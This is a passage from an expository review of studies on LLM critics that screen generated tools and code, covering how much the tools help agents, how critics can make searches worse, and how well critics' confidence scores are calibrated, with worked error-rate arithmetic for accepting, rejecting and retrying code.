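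A smaller share of the 8B model's tools probably worked before screening, which would explain part of this. Sun and colleagues inspected the 8B model's accepted tools and found logic errors that would cause runtime failures. They don't report which model acted as the critic, and their design allows it to differ from the model that generated the tools, so the critic's strength could also have contributed.

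The critic rejected a tool in the appendix that was described as looking up the wind speed of any hurricane. The failed question was about Hurricane Ernesto, and the code searched image titles for that name and a misspelling of it. The tool might well have passed a test on the original question, but anyone reading the code can see that the name is hard-coded.

The fault may be less serious than the researchers suggest. They say that the tool fails on all other hurricanes, but the published excerpt also accepts any title that contains "hurricane" or "storm", so it would accept "Hurricane Katrina". The excerpt is abridged, so the full code may have failed for another reason. The second tool, which was supposed to identify tall, slender buildings, passed the scan of its code but contained three defects and failed at runtime.

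With GPT-5 as the generator, ToolSmith produced 264 tools. In tests on 13 benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.0 points, depending on the agent and on whether the benchmark resembled the questions that had prompted the tools. The best tools seem to have made the agent identify what was in an image before searching for facts about it. One question, about a picture of a man, was when "he" gave $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative. With only the original tools, the agent searched without identifying the man and wrongly credited Eric Schmidt. A generated tool identified him as Reed Hastings, and one search then gave the year.

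When the added tools lowered the agent's performance, a few that returned wrong information caused much of the drop. The agent sometimes used a generated tool's wrong answer even though one of the original tools had already returned the right one. A faulty tool that passes screening can therefore do more harm than a wasted call, because its presence in the library may lead the agent to rely on its output.

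The overall gain doesn't show how much the critic contributed, because Sun and colleagues report no test without it. If the checks passed nearly everything GPT-5 wrote, most of the critic's effect must have come from the revisions it prompted. Sun and colleagues also don't compare the critic's scores for individual tools with how much those tools later helped, so it's unclear whether a tool that averaged 5 was any more useful than one that barely passed with 3.

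### Whether agents benefit from the tools they use

ToolSmith's agents did not consistently gain more where they used generated tools more often. They called at least one generated tool on 41% of questions from familiar benchmarks and 16% from unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that gains follow use, which fits the 8B agent's gains of 2.2 points on familiar benchmarks and 1.3 on unfamiliar ones. But the 32B and GPT-5 agents gained more on unfamiliar benchmarks (3.0 and 2.4 points) than on familiar ones (1.7 and 1.0).

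Other benchmarks show a similar gap between use and benefit. Li describes SkillFlow-Bench, in which agents build and repair a library over 166 tasks. With a library, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.65% to 71.08%. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.60 points despite a skill-use rate of 66.87%, and GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6.02 points. In another benchmark, agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not they needed them.

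Even published skills often make no difference. SWE-Skills-Bench tested 49 public software engineering skills on about 565 tasks. According to Li, the average gain in pass rate was only 1.2%. Thirty-nine of the skills brought no improvement, and three made the results worse. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report that SkillsBench also found that skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, especially when a model wrote them. They list Tool-Genesis among the benchmarks that evaluate generated code by measures such as unit tests and compliance with requirements. Such benchmarks come closer to measuring whether a tool is right on new inputs than whether it helps an agent.

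A system called SkillGen decides whether to admit a candidate skill by its net effect, which is the number of tasks the skill repairs minus the number it breaks. Suppose a skill fixes six tasks that the agent used to fail and breaks four that it used to pass. A check on the previously failed tasks alone would count six successes, but the net gain is two.

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the "marginal tool utility" of a tool call as the agent's chance of solving the task just after the call minus its chance just before. Measuring this directly would mean restarting the agent many times from both points. Instead, they had GPT-5.4 read the record and decide whether each call had raised the chance of success. They classed a tool as useful if it had more useful calls than useless ones.

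The test used 25 tasks in which an agent repaired faulty software and could read system logs, developers' chat messages and project tickets. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge labelled 52 calls to the logs useful and 27 useless, a net score of +25. The chat scored −35 and the tickets −30. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the logs scored +5, the chat −17 and the tickets −28.

The researchers then removed the tools and ran the agents again.

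| Tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex: tasks solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The labels matched the direction of the effects. Removing the chat and tickets did no apparent harm, and removing the logs reduced the number of tasks solved. But the differences are only a few tasks, and the experiment removed the chat and tickets together. The labels are also a poor guide to how much a tool helps. Without the logs, Gemini solved four fewer tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex three fewer, although the judge's total for the logs was much lower for Gemini.

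Counting calls can also mislead. If an agent gets nothing from a tool nine times and finds the decisive clue on the tenth, the tool scores −8, yet without it the agent might fail the task. The judge in this study also saw existing tools in use. A critic screening a tool before use has to predict its usefulness before the agent has called it, which is probably much harder.

### When a critic does worse than no critic

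Removing a tool and rerunning the agent shows what the tool contributes, and the same method works for a critic. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared searches with and without a critic. The critic in their experiments guides the search rather than screening code. The search looks for the best way to make predictions from a table of data, choosing from 96 prepared combinations of model and settings. In each of eight rounds, the critic uses the results so far to pick the next combination to try, and the search keeps the best one found. Without the critic, the search picks combinations at random.

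With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. AUC typically dropped by about 0.03, but on the Adult dataset it fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even a perfect critic would have improved on random choice by less than 0.01, because eight random picks from this set usually include a very good one.

Stronger critics did less damage. A 14B model stayed within 0.012 of random choice on all six datasets, though a 70B model was still worse than random choice on five of them, by up to 0.031. The loss also largely disappeared on three datasets when the search had 250 combinations and 20 rounds. The result therefore doesn't establish that critics usually make outcomes worse, only that they can.

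The kind of error mattered more than the number of errors. Du and colleagues replaced some of the choices made by a good search rule with random ones. Even replacing all of them lowered the result by less than 0.005, since a random choice is no worse than what the search would do without a critic. With deliberately bad choices, the results usually held up until those choices made up 60% to 90% of the rounds, and then dropped. The weak critic's behaviour on Adult was closer to making deliberately bad choices than random ones. It found a strong combination in the first round and kept evaluating it favourably, but went on to suggest steadily worse ones.

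A simple model gives a condition that a critic has to meet to be worth using. Suppose that in each round the critic does one of three things:

- With probability q, it makes a competent choice, as good as the best of m random picks.
- With probability β, it makes a choice that can't improve the result.
- Otherwise, it picks at random.

A competent round is worth m random picks, a wasted round is worth none, and a random round is worth one. The average value of a round, counted in random picks, is therefore:

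```
q × m + β × 0 + (1 − q − β) × 1 = 1 + q(m − 1) − β
```

Without a critic, each round is worth exactly one pick. A critic can do better than that only if q(m − 1) is greater than β. For example, if the critic is competent in 30% of rounds (q = 0.3) and m = 3, it must waste less than 60% of all rounds (β < 0.6).

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suppose half of all combinations are good. A random pick is then good 50% of the time, and the best of three is good 87.5% of the time. A critic that is competent in 30% of rounds, wastes 30% and picks at random in the other 40% finds a good combination in 46.25% of rounds (0.3 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50%). This critic easily meets the condition but does worse than random choice, because extra picks add little when the first one is likely to succeed. Du and colleagues didn't measure q, m or β for real critics, so the formula shows how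 a critic can hurt results but can't be used to predict whether a particular one will.

The result for random errors probably doesn't carry over to tool libraries. The search tests every combination and keeps the best, so a bad suggestion only wastes a round. In a library, one random error can affect many later tasks unless something tests the tools after the critic accepts them.

The remedy may carry over better to tool libraries. Du and colleagues tried a rule that made the next choice at random whenever the latest suggestion failed to improve the result. Across six datasets, the average result went from 0.0054 below random search to 0.0005 above it, though the rule doesn't guarantee a good result on every dataset. Developers of a tool library could similarly let measured results overrule the critic's approval. To find out whether the critic helps at all, they could admit every tool that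 passes the trial run and compare the agent's results with those from the critic's selection.

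## Whether a critic's confidence matches how often it is right

Critics often attach a number to a verdict, such as a 90% chance that a tool is correct. If these numbers were reliable, a developer could estimate how many faulty tools would enter a library at any threshold. In published tests the numbers are usually too high, which is fairly easy to correct. Critics also often give correct and defective code nearly the same number, which is harder to fix.

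### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a critic's scores match how often it is right. If a critic is well calibrated, about 90% of the programs it scores at 0.9 are correct, as are about 60% of those it scores at 0.6. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct programs from defective ones, regardless of the scores' exact values. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

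A critic can discriminate well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. The critic in the earlier example, which scored correct programs 0.95 and defective ones 0.90, discriminated perfectly but was poorly calibrated. A critic that scores every program at the base rate of correct programs is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct programs from defective ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts programs into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct programs in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

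```
ECE = sum over groups of
      (programs in group / all programs) × |share correct − average score|
```

The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each score with what happened, counting a correct program as 1 and a defective one as 0:

```
Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²
```

Lower is better, but what counts as low depends on the base rate. Someone who always answers with the base rate b gets a Brier score of b × (1 − b). The skill score measures the improvement on that constant answer:

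```
skill score = (b × (1 − b) − Brier score) / (b × (1 − b))
```

A perfect critic has a skill score of 1, the constant answer has 0, and anything negative is worse than the constant answer.

Suppose a critic scores 100 programs, using only two values:

| Critic's score | Programs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the upper group and zero in the lower, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For the Brier score, each correct program adds 0.01 in the upper group and 0.16 in the lower, while each defective one adds 0.81 and 0.36 respectively. These sum to 24.6, or 0.246 per program. Since 66 of the 100 programs are correct, a constant confidence of 0.66 would score 0.224. The critic's skill score is therefore about −0.10.

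Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.222, for a skill score of 0.01. The scores would then be calibrated, but they would still barely separate correct programs from defective ones. The AUC would stay at 0.55, because relabelling doesn't change the order of the programs. Accepting only the upper group would still admit 18 of the 34 defective programs and reject 24 of the 66 correct ones.

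Relabelling does make the problem visible, though. A developer who wanted 90% of the library to be correct would have accepted the upper group on its old scores, but would reject both groups on the new ones.

### Whose confidence the number expresses

Most published work on code measures a generator's confidence in its own output. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, and researchers average or multiply these probabilities. The result reflects how predictable the text was, not whether the program works. The faulty `median` is short, ordinary Python, so a generator could easily assign it a high probability.

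A critic's confidence comes from a separate reading of the finished code. The critic may output a number, or researchers may use the probability it assigned to answering "yes". Other methods sample many programs or judgements and measure how much they agree.

A critic's confidence score can refer either to the code being correct or to the critic's verdict being correct. A critic that gives `median` a 10% chance of being correct, and rejects it, is 90% confident in its verdict. If a log records only "confidence: 0.9", readers can't tell whether the critic was confident in the code or in its decision to reject it.

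### Asking a model about its own code

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, compared a generator's token probabilities with the same model's later assessment of its code. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, which are all old models now. The models wrote functions from HumanEval and MBPP docstrings, filled in a missing line in 1,988 functions from open-source Python projects, and repaired one-line bugs. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests, except in 3,000 repair tasks without tests, where it had to match the human fix exactly.

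To get the later opinion, the researchers showed the model the task and its own code in a new prompt. In one version, the model wrote its confidence as a number. In another, it answered true or false, and the researchers used the probability of "true", either unchanged or divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". The table gives GPT-3.5's skill scores before and after a correction called Platt scaling.

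| Confidence measure | Missing lines | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | −0.87 → 0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.09 → 0.00 |
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 → 0.07 | −1.70 → 0.15 | −2.50 → 0.07 |
| True or false, probability as it stood | −0.13 → 0.00 | −0.47 → 0.12 | −0.64 → 0.09 |
| True or false, as a share | −0.15 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.14 | −0.11 → 0.11 |
| Written number | −0.92 → 0.00 | −0.24 → −0.05 | −0.17 → 0.02 |

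Before the correction, only one of the 15 scores beats the constant answer, and only by 0.01. The average token probability can be too high because it stays high even when one token is a bad guess. When GPT-3.5's average for a missing line was above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time. The product of the token probabilities shrinks with length, so 50 tokens at 0.95 each give a confidence of only 8%. The product is therefore far too low for whole functions but tolerable for single lines.

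The written confidence number had the worst skill score, which was negative for every combination of model and dataset in the study and never rose above 0.02 after rescaling. A model's statement that it was "90% confident" was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the code would pass.

Platt scaling turns raw confidence into a probability by fitting a two-parameter curve to programs whose outcomes are known. Spiess and colleagues fitted it on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, in rotation. Average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but rescaling can lower ECE even when a score contains no information. The best-fitting curve is then nearly flat, so every program gets roughly the base rate and the ECE drops to almost zero. The researchers call this "bucket collapse". It happened to all three forms of self-judgement on missing lines, where the skill score after rescaling is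 0.00.

The correction also needs labelled data from similar work. It could need more than 64 programs before it produced any positive skill, and results kept improving into the hundreds. A curve fitted on one set of function-writing tasks worked nearly as well on the other, with average skill falling from 0.14 to 0.12 for one of the true-or-false measures. But when a curve fitted on missing lines was applied to whole functions, the product measure's skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

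Adding similar examples to the prompt helped more than rescaling alone. When the prompt included the true outcomes of five earlier completions similar to the new one, GPT-3.5's true-or-false answers on missing lines reached a skill score of 0.08, or 0.15 after rescaling. With five randomly chosen examples, the score was −0.29, or 0.00 after rescaling. A record of past verdicts and outcomes might therefore help a critic if the past code resembles the new code.

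A skill score of 0.15 is better than it looks. Spiess and colleagues mention that Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the website 538 reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions. Still, 0.15 means that the critic's confidence has only 15% less squared error than giving the same confidence every time.

### Separate corrections for different kinds of code

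A single correction curve can be right on average but wrong for every program it covers, for example if scores are too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Multicalibration requires the scores to match the outcomes within each of several overlapping groups, such as Rust programs or long programs.

Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, applied multicalibration to generators' token probabilities. Three open models wrote ten solutions to each problem in three benchmarks, for a total of 171,420 programs. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which has competition problems in Python; MultiPL-E, which has HumanEval problems in other languages; and McEval, which covers 40 languages. The researchers grouped the programs by language, length and complexity.

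Their most consistent method repeatedly finds the combination of group and score range with the largest mismatch, accounting for the combination's size, and fits a small correction there. It stops when the corrections no longer improve the Brier score on separate validation data. The table gives skill scores for the raw probabilities, for Platt scaling, and for this method.

| Generator | LiveCodeBench | MultiPL-E | McEval |
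|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | −0.54 → 0.38 → 0.48 | −0.35 → 0.06 → 0.22 | −0.24 → 0.16 → 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | −0.08 → 0.19 → 0.76 | −2.07 → 0.07 → 0.10 | −0.23 → 0.10 → 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | not reported | −1.63 → 0.13 → 0.15 | −0.67 → 0.09 → 0.48 |

In every case, using groups helped and the raw probabilities were worse than a constant answer. But the gain depends on the method. A similar procedure that shifts scores by a fixed amount in small groups can overfit. It left GPT-OSS at −1.86 on MultiPL-E, where ordinary Platt scaling reached 0.07.

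GPT-OSS's result of 0.76 on LiveCodeBench probably overstates how useful the method would be for screening. According to Campos and colleagues, most of the model's failures on this benchmark were answers with no executable code, and about 91% of the answers that contained code were correct. Grouping answers by code length could identify the ones without code, but a one-line script could also do this.

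The paper also reports large gains in accuracy when any score of at least 0.5 counts as "correct". For DeepSeek's model on McEval, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 73.4% with Platt scaling and to 84.6% with the grouped method. The low starting figure probably means that nearly all the raw scores were above 0.5, in which case 28.8% is the share of correct programs. Rejecting every program would then have scored 71.2%, about two points less than Platt scaling and 13 less than the grouped method.

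Programming language was the most useful single grouping, and complexity was the least useful. For Qwen3-Coder on McEval, the average squared mismatch before correction was 0.064 for Python and 0.556 for Rust. Platt scaling reduced the Rust figure only to 0.250, while the grouped method reduced it to 0.036. A correction fitted mainly on Python tools is therefore likely to fail on tools in other languages.

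A low ECE can be misleading here too, because a confidence score with a lower ECE can be less useful. In one comparison on LiveCodeBench, a simple correction of the probabilities of the code tokens gave an ECE of 0.014 and a skill score of 0.12. A grouped correction of the same probabilities gave a much worse ECE of 0.082 but a better skill score of 0.40.

Some of the skill gained from groups doesn't come from reading the code. If most of a model's Rust programs fail, lowering every Rust score improves the average but doesn't help distinguish a correct Rust program from a defective one.

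### Signals that fail on new data

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's confidence in its own verdict is informative. Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS wrote up to ten programs per problem, then judged each one with a single "yes" or "no". The researchers treated whether the program was correct and whether the verdict was correct as separate questions. For example, a model that rejects the faulty `median` gives a correct verdict on an incorrect program.

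The published acceptance rates and accuracies imply the following error rates for the verdicts. The last column shows how well the model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

| Model and benchmark | Programs correct | False acceptance | False rejection | AUC of confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 31% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40% | 65% | 18% | 0.56 |
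| GPT-OSS, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 24% | 50% | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS, BigCodeBench | 46% | 32% | 45% | 0.60 |

On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder accepted about two-thirds of its own defective programs, and its confidence barely helped identify which verdicts were wrong. GPT-OSS normally reasons before answering, but the experiment made it answer immediately. Letting it reason on a sample of the problems raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and defective programs) from 62.4% to 67.8%.

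A model's internal state contains more information than its answer. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this state just before the model answers, to predict whether the verdict would be right. On LiveCodeBench, the probe for GPT-OSS reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for the model's stated probabilities. But on BigCodeBench, the same probe scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The probe for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.70 on LiveCodeBench to 0.48 on BigCodeBench.

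Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the internal state that determines the verdict. They trained a method to select a small part of the state that, when copied from one judgement into another, would make the second judgement take on the first one's answer. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to that part fell from 0.76 to 0.73 when the programming language changed, while the ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The restricted probe showed no clear advantage for GPT-OSS, and no method for predicting which verdicts were right transferred reliably in both directions between the two benchmarks.

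Predictions of whether the program was correct transferred better, because much of what they measure is the difficulty of the task. A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's state before it had written any code predicted correctness as well as one that read the state while it was judging the code (AUC 0.89 for both). When the researchers compared programs written for the same problem, AUC dropped to between 0.58 and 0.64 after a change of language. Such a predictor might give the faulty `median` and the correct one the same high score because median functions are usually written correctly.

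Agreement between samples was no more dependable. One such measure, the similarity of the model's internal states across several attempts, performed at chance for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and for GPT-OSS on BigCodeBench. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, a study of three small code models, had better results with a true-or-false question that drew on several samples. This measure correlated with correctness more strongly than the model's written confidence and three other measures, all of which were weak.

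These results measure discrimination, which is how well a signal ranks correct programs above incorrect ones. Campos and colleagues do not report calibration error, so the probabilities could be wrong even when the signal still ranks programs well in a new language. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task also works on another.

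### Critics of whole patches

There is less evidence on calibration for critics of larger pieces of work, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup close to real screening. Agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. Another agent based on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could read the whole project but couldn't run anything. In a second version, the reviewer was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In a third, it saw only the task and the original project, before any patch existed.

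| Model | Patches that succeeded | Reviewer's average estimate | AUC, ordinary review | AUC, bug-hunting review | AUC, before any patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average estimate and the success rate, so Gemini's was at least 0.55. The ordinary reviews barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, and for all three models they did slightly worse than estimates made without seeing the patch. With 100 tasks, the differences between columns could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success before it saw the patch, because the agent might not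 know the exact name of a browser setting. After it saw a tidy-looking patch, its estimate was 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In another task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct because it added the missing field in the right style. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix also failed. The extra work raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52.

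GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration seems to have improved only because the bug-hunting prompt lowered its estimates almost uniformly, by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews improved calibration more, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01. But the AUC was 0.58, so the low ECE looks like the result of bucket collapse, where most patches get an estimate near 35%. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones, which would mean the prompt helped them tell the two apart, but the samples were too small to confirm this.

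Critics were not reliably right when they agreed, either. Before any patch, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models may judge patches better, but their calibration could also appear to improve without any change in judgment. A reviewer that gives every patch a 77% chance of success becomes well calibrated once 77% of patches succeed, even though it doesn't distinguish good patches from bad ones.

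Training on more data can improve a critic's calibration considerably. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained critics to read the full record of an agent's work and answer yes or no. A critic's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a critic trained on 500 records had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48, about seven times that of a critic trained on 100,000.

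The mix of examples also mattered. In the table, each critic scored 32 attempts per task by an agent using Qwen3-Coder-Max. The last column shows the share of tasks that the critic's highest-scored attempt solved.

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | ECE | Tasks solved by top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
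| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Discrimination and selection hardly change down the table, but ECE more than quadruples, probably because a critic learns the base rate of success in its training data. The agent succeeded about 67% of the time, while a 1:8 mix contains 11% successes. The 56-point difference is close to the measured ECE of 0.541. The same subtraction gives 0.17 for the 1:1 mix and 0.34 for 1:2, which are also close to the measured values, but its estimate for 1:4 is too high.

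If this explanation is right, a critic trained on one generator's work would become miscalibrated as soon as a better generator replaced it. A best-of-32 test wouldn't reveal the problem. Shum and colleagues found two early critics that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, although one had three times the calibration error of the other. When they used the critics' scores as rewards for training an agent, training improved steadily with the better-calibrated one and collapsed with the other. (The better-calibrated critic also had a higher AUC, so calibration may not be the only cause.)

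### Passing tests or working in use

Much of the other research on critics' confidence covers judges of answers in general, and it mostly agrees that they are overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) takes this as established, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured it for 14 models on a general judging benchmark. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) shows that reading confidence from token probabilities can mislead, because they can exceed 0.999 for almost everything when a judge gives its answer in a structured format. With three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities tended to be higher when the judge was wrong (AUC 0.32 to 0.49).

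Wrong answers that are more elaborate than the right ones also seem to make a judge's confidence less informative. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a judge's confidence detected its own errors with an AUC of 0.84 when the right and wrong answers matched in style, and 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate.

For code, the table sets out what each study measured and against which outcome.

| Study | Object judged | Models | Outcome used as truth | Result |
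|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | The model's own lines, functions and repairs | GPT-3.5, Codex, CodeGen2 | Passing tests, or matching the human fix | Raw skill mostly negative, at best 0.15 after rescaling |
| Campos and colleagues, on multicalibration | The model's own functions | Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Passing tests | Raw skill always negative, 0.10 to 0.76 with groups |
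| Campos and colleagues, on changed data | The model's own programs and its verdicts on them | Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS | Passing tests | AUC of confidence in verdicts 0.54 to 0.67, no calibration error reported |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Patches by the same model | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Passing tests | Average estimates of 61% to 77%, success rates of 22% to 35% |
| Shum and colleagues | Records of agents' work | Trained critics based on Qwen3 | Passing tests | ECE from 0.08 to 0.54, depending on the training mix |
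| Kumarappan and colleagues | Short completions | A model that rates helpfulness | Human ratings | Rating too high in 31 of 50 analysed cases |

The last row uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean tuning a judge to agree with people. Kumarappan and colleagues describe 31 inflated ratings, 19 of which went to plausible code with small logical errors, such as an off-by-one boundary. Human raters caught those errors, but their ratings are still opinions about the code.

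Nearly everything else in the table is calibrated to passing tests, so weak tests distort what a score means as well as the labels. If 90% of the programs a critic scores at 0.9 pass, but one in ten of those has a fault the tests miss, then only 81% of the programs scored at 0.9 are correct.

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) ask the narrower question of which parts of a program someone would have to edit to make it correct. They also use tests to decide when a repair is complete. Such estimates would be convenient in screening, because a reviewer could look first at an expression like `len(values) // 2` if it had a high probability of needing an edit.

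*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* compares models' confidence with whether developers accepted the suggested code, using more than 24 million interactions in their editors. A general Platt correction gave no consistent benefit, but corrections fitted to individual developers could help when there was enough data on each. Acceptance doesn't show that the code was correct, because a developer in a hurry could accept the faulty `median` for the same reasons that a critic would.

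None of this work covers judging tools for an agent's library. *MICE for CATs* (2025), which Gros and Devanbu cite, is about how confident tool-using agents are, but an agent can be right to call a tool that turns out to be broken. Calibrating a critic to a library's actual use would require a log that links the critic's score for each tool at admission to the results of later calls to that tool.

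Such a log would have no outcomes for rejected tools, because they never get used. A developer could learn from it that tools scored at 0.9 work only 70% of the time, but not whether tools scored at 0.3 would have worked. To find that out, the developer would have to run some rejected tools on held-out tests or in settings where a wrong answer does no harm.

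## Turning a verdict into a decision to accept, reject or test

Even without such a log, a developer can use the base rate and the critic's two error rates to estimate how many defective tools the critic will let into a library. Most of the examples below use a false acceptance rate of 23% and a false rejection rate of 16%, which are GPT-4.1-mini's rates on short Java functions in Crupi and colleagues' study. A critic's rates on real tools could be quite different.

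### How much accepted code is defective

Take 1,000 functions, half of them correct. The critic accepts 23% of the 500 defective ones, which is 115, and 84% of the 500 correct ones, which is 420. Of the 535 functions it accepts, 115 are defective, or 21%. For any base rate b:

```
D = (1 − b) × false acceptance rate
C = b × (1 − false rejection rate)
defective share of accepted code = D / (D + C)
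```

| Correct before screening | Accepted code that is defective | Rejected code that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 65% |
| 50% | 21% | 17% |
| 10% | 71% | 2% |

The critic is equally good in all three rows. Its acceptance always multiplies the odds that a function is defective by about 0.27 (0.23 / 0.84), but the odds before its verdict are 1 to 9 in the first row and 9 to 1 in the last. The last column shows that when 90% of submissions are correct, nearly two-thirds of the critic's rejections are wrong, so a developer who deletes everything it rejects will mostly delete good code.

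A better generator can help more than a better critic. In the middle row, halving the false acceptance rate would lower the defective share from 21% to 12%, while raising the base rate from 50% to 75% would lower it to 8%. The 8% figure holds only if the critic spots the remaining defects as easily as before, which is doubtful because a better generator probably makes subtler mistakes.

### What retries do

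Many pipelines allow rejected code to be revised and resubmitted. ToolSmith, for example, allows two revisions, so its critic may review three versions of a tool. If a defect survives both revisions and the three verdicts are independent, the critic rejects all three versions with probability 0.77³, or 46%. The defective tool therefore enters the library 54% of the time. At a base rate of 50%, the defective share of the library rises from 21% to 35%.

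Three readings can also reduce errors if the pipeline combines them differently. These figures again assume independent verdicts.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 23% | 16% |
| At least one of three accepts | 54% | 0.4% |
| At least two of three accept | 13% | 7% |
| All three accept | 1% | 41% |

Asking the generator for an entirely new candidate after each rejection raises the defective share of accepted code, because tasks differ in difficulty. If every task were equally hard, that share would stay the same however many candidates the generator wrote. For example, half the tasks might be easy, with 90% of candidates correct, and half hard, with 10% correct. In the first round, 21% of accepted candidates would be defective. The critic would reject far more candidates for the hard tasks, so those would make up about three-quarters of the second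 round, where 40% of accepted candidates would be defective. If the generator kept trying until every task had an accepted candidate, 37% of the final library would be defective.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (previously titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), using tests in place of a critic. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and ran the benchmark's ordinary tests on them. They then used the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to check which of the passing programs were correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often defective when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited attempts.

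The defective share also rose with the number of attempts, for the same reason as in the example. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the hard tasks that remained, a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each defective one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The defective share rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

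Unlike those tests, a critic sometimes rejects a correct program. Each false rejection leads to another attempt, which gives a defective program another chance to pass.

### When critics make the same mistakes

In practice, a critic's verdicts on the same code are not independent. A critic that misses the even-length case in `median` once is likely to miss it again, because the code looks just as plausible on the second reading. The next table shows how this affects three readings. In the middle column, a fifth of defects are hard to spot, and the critic accepts them 80% of the time. It accepts the rest about 9% of the time. The average false acceptance rate is 23% in every column.

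| Rule | Independent verdicts | Some defects harder to spot | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three accepts | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| At least two of three accept | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| All three accept | 1% | 10% | 23% |

Correlation makes retries less harmful than one would expect from the 54%, but it also removes most of the apparent protection from extra readings. Under the strictest rule, moderate correlation makes false acceptance about eight times as common as it would be if the readings were independent.

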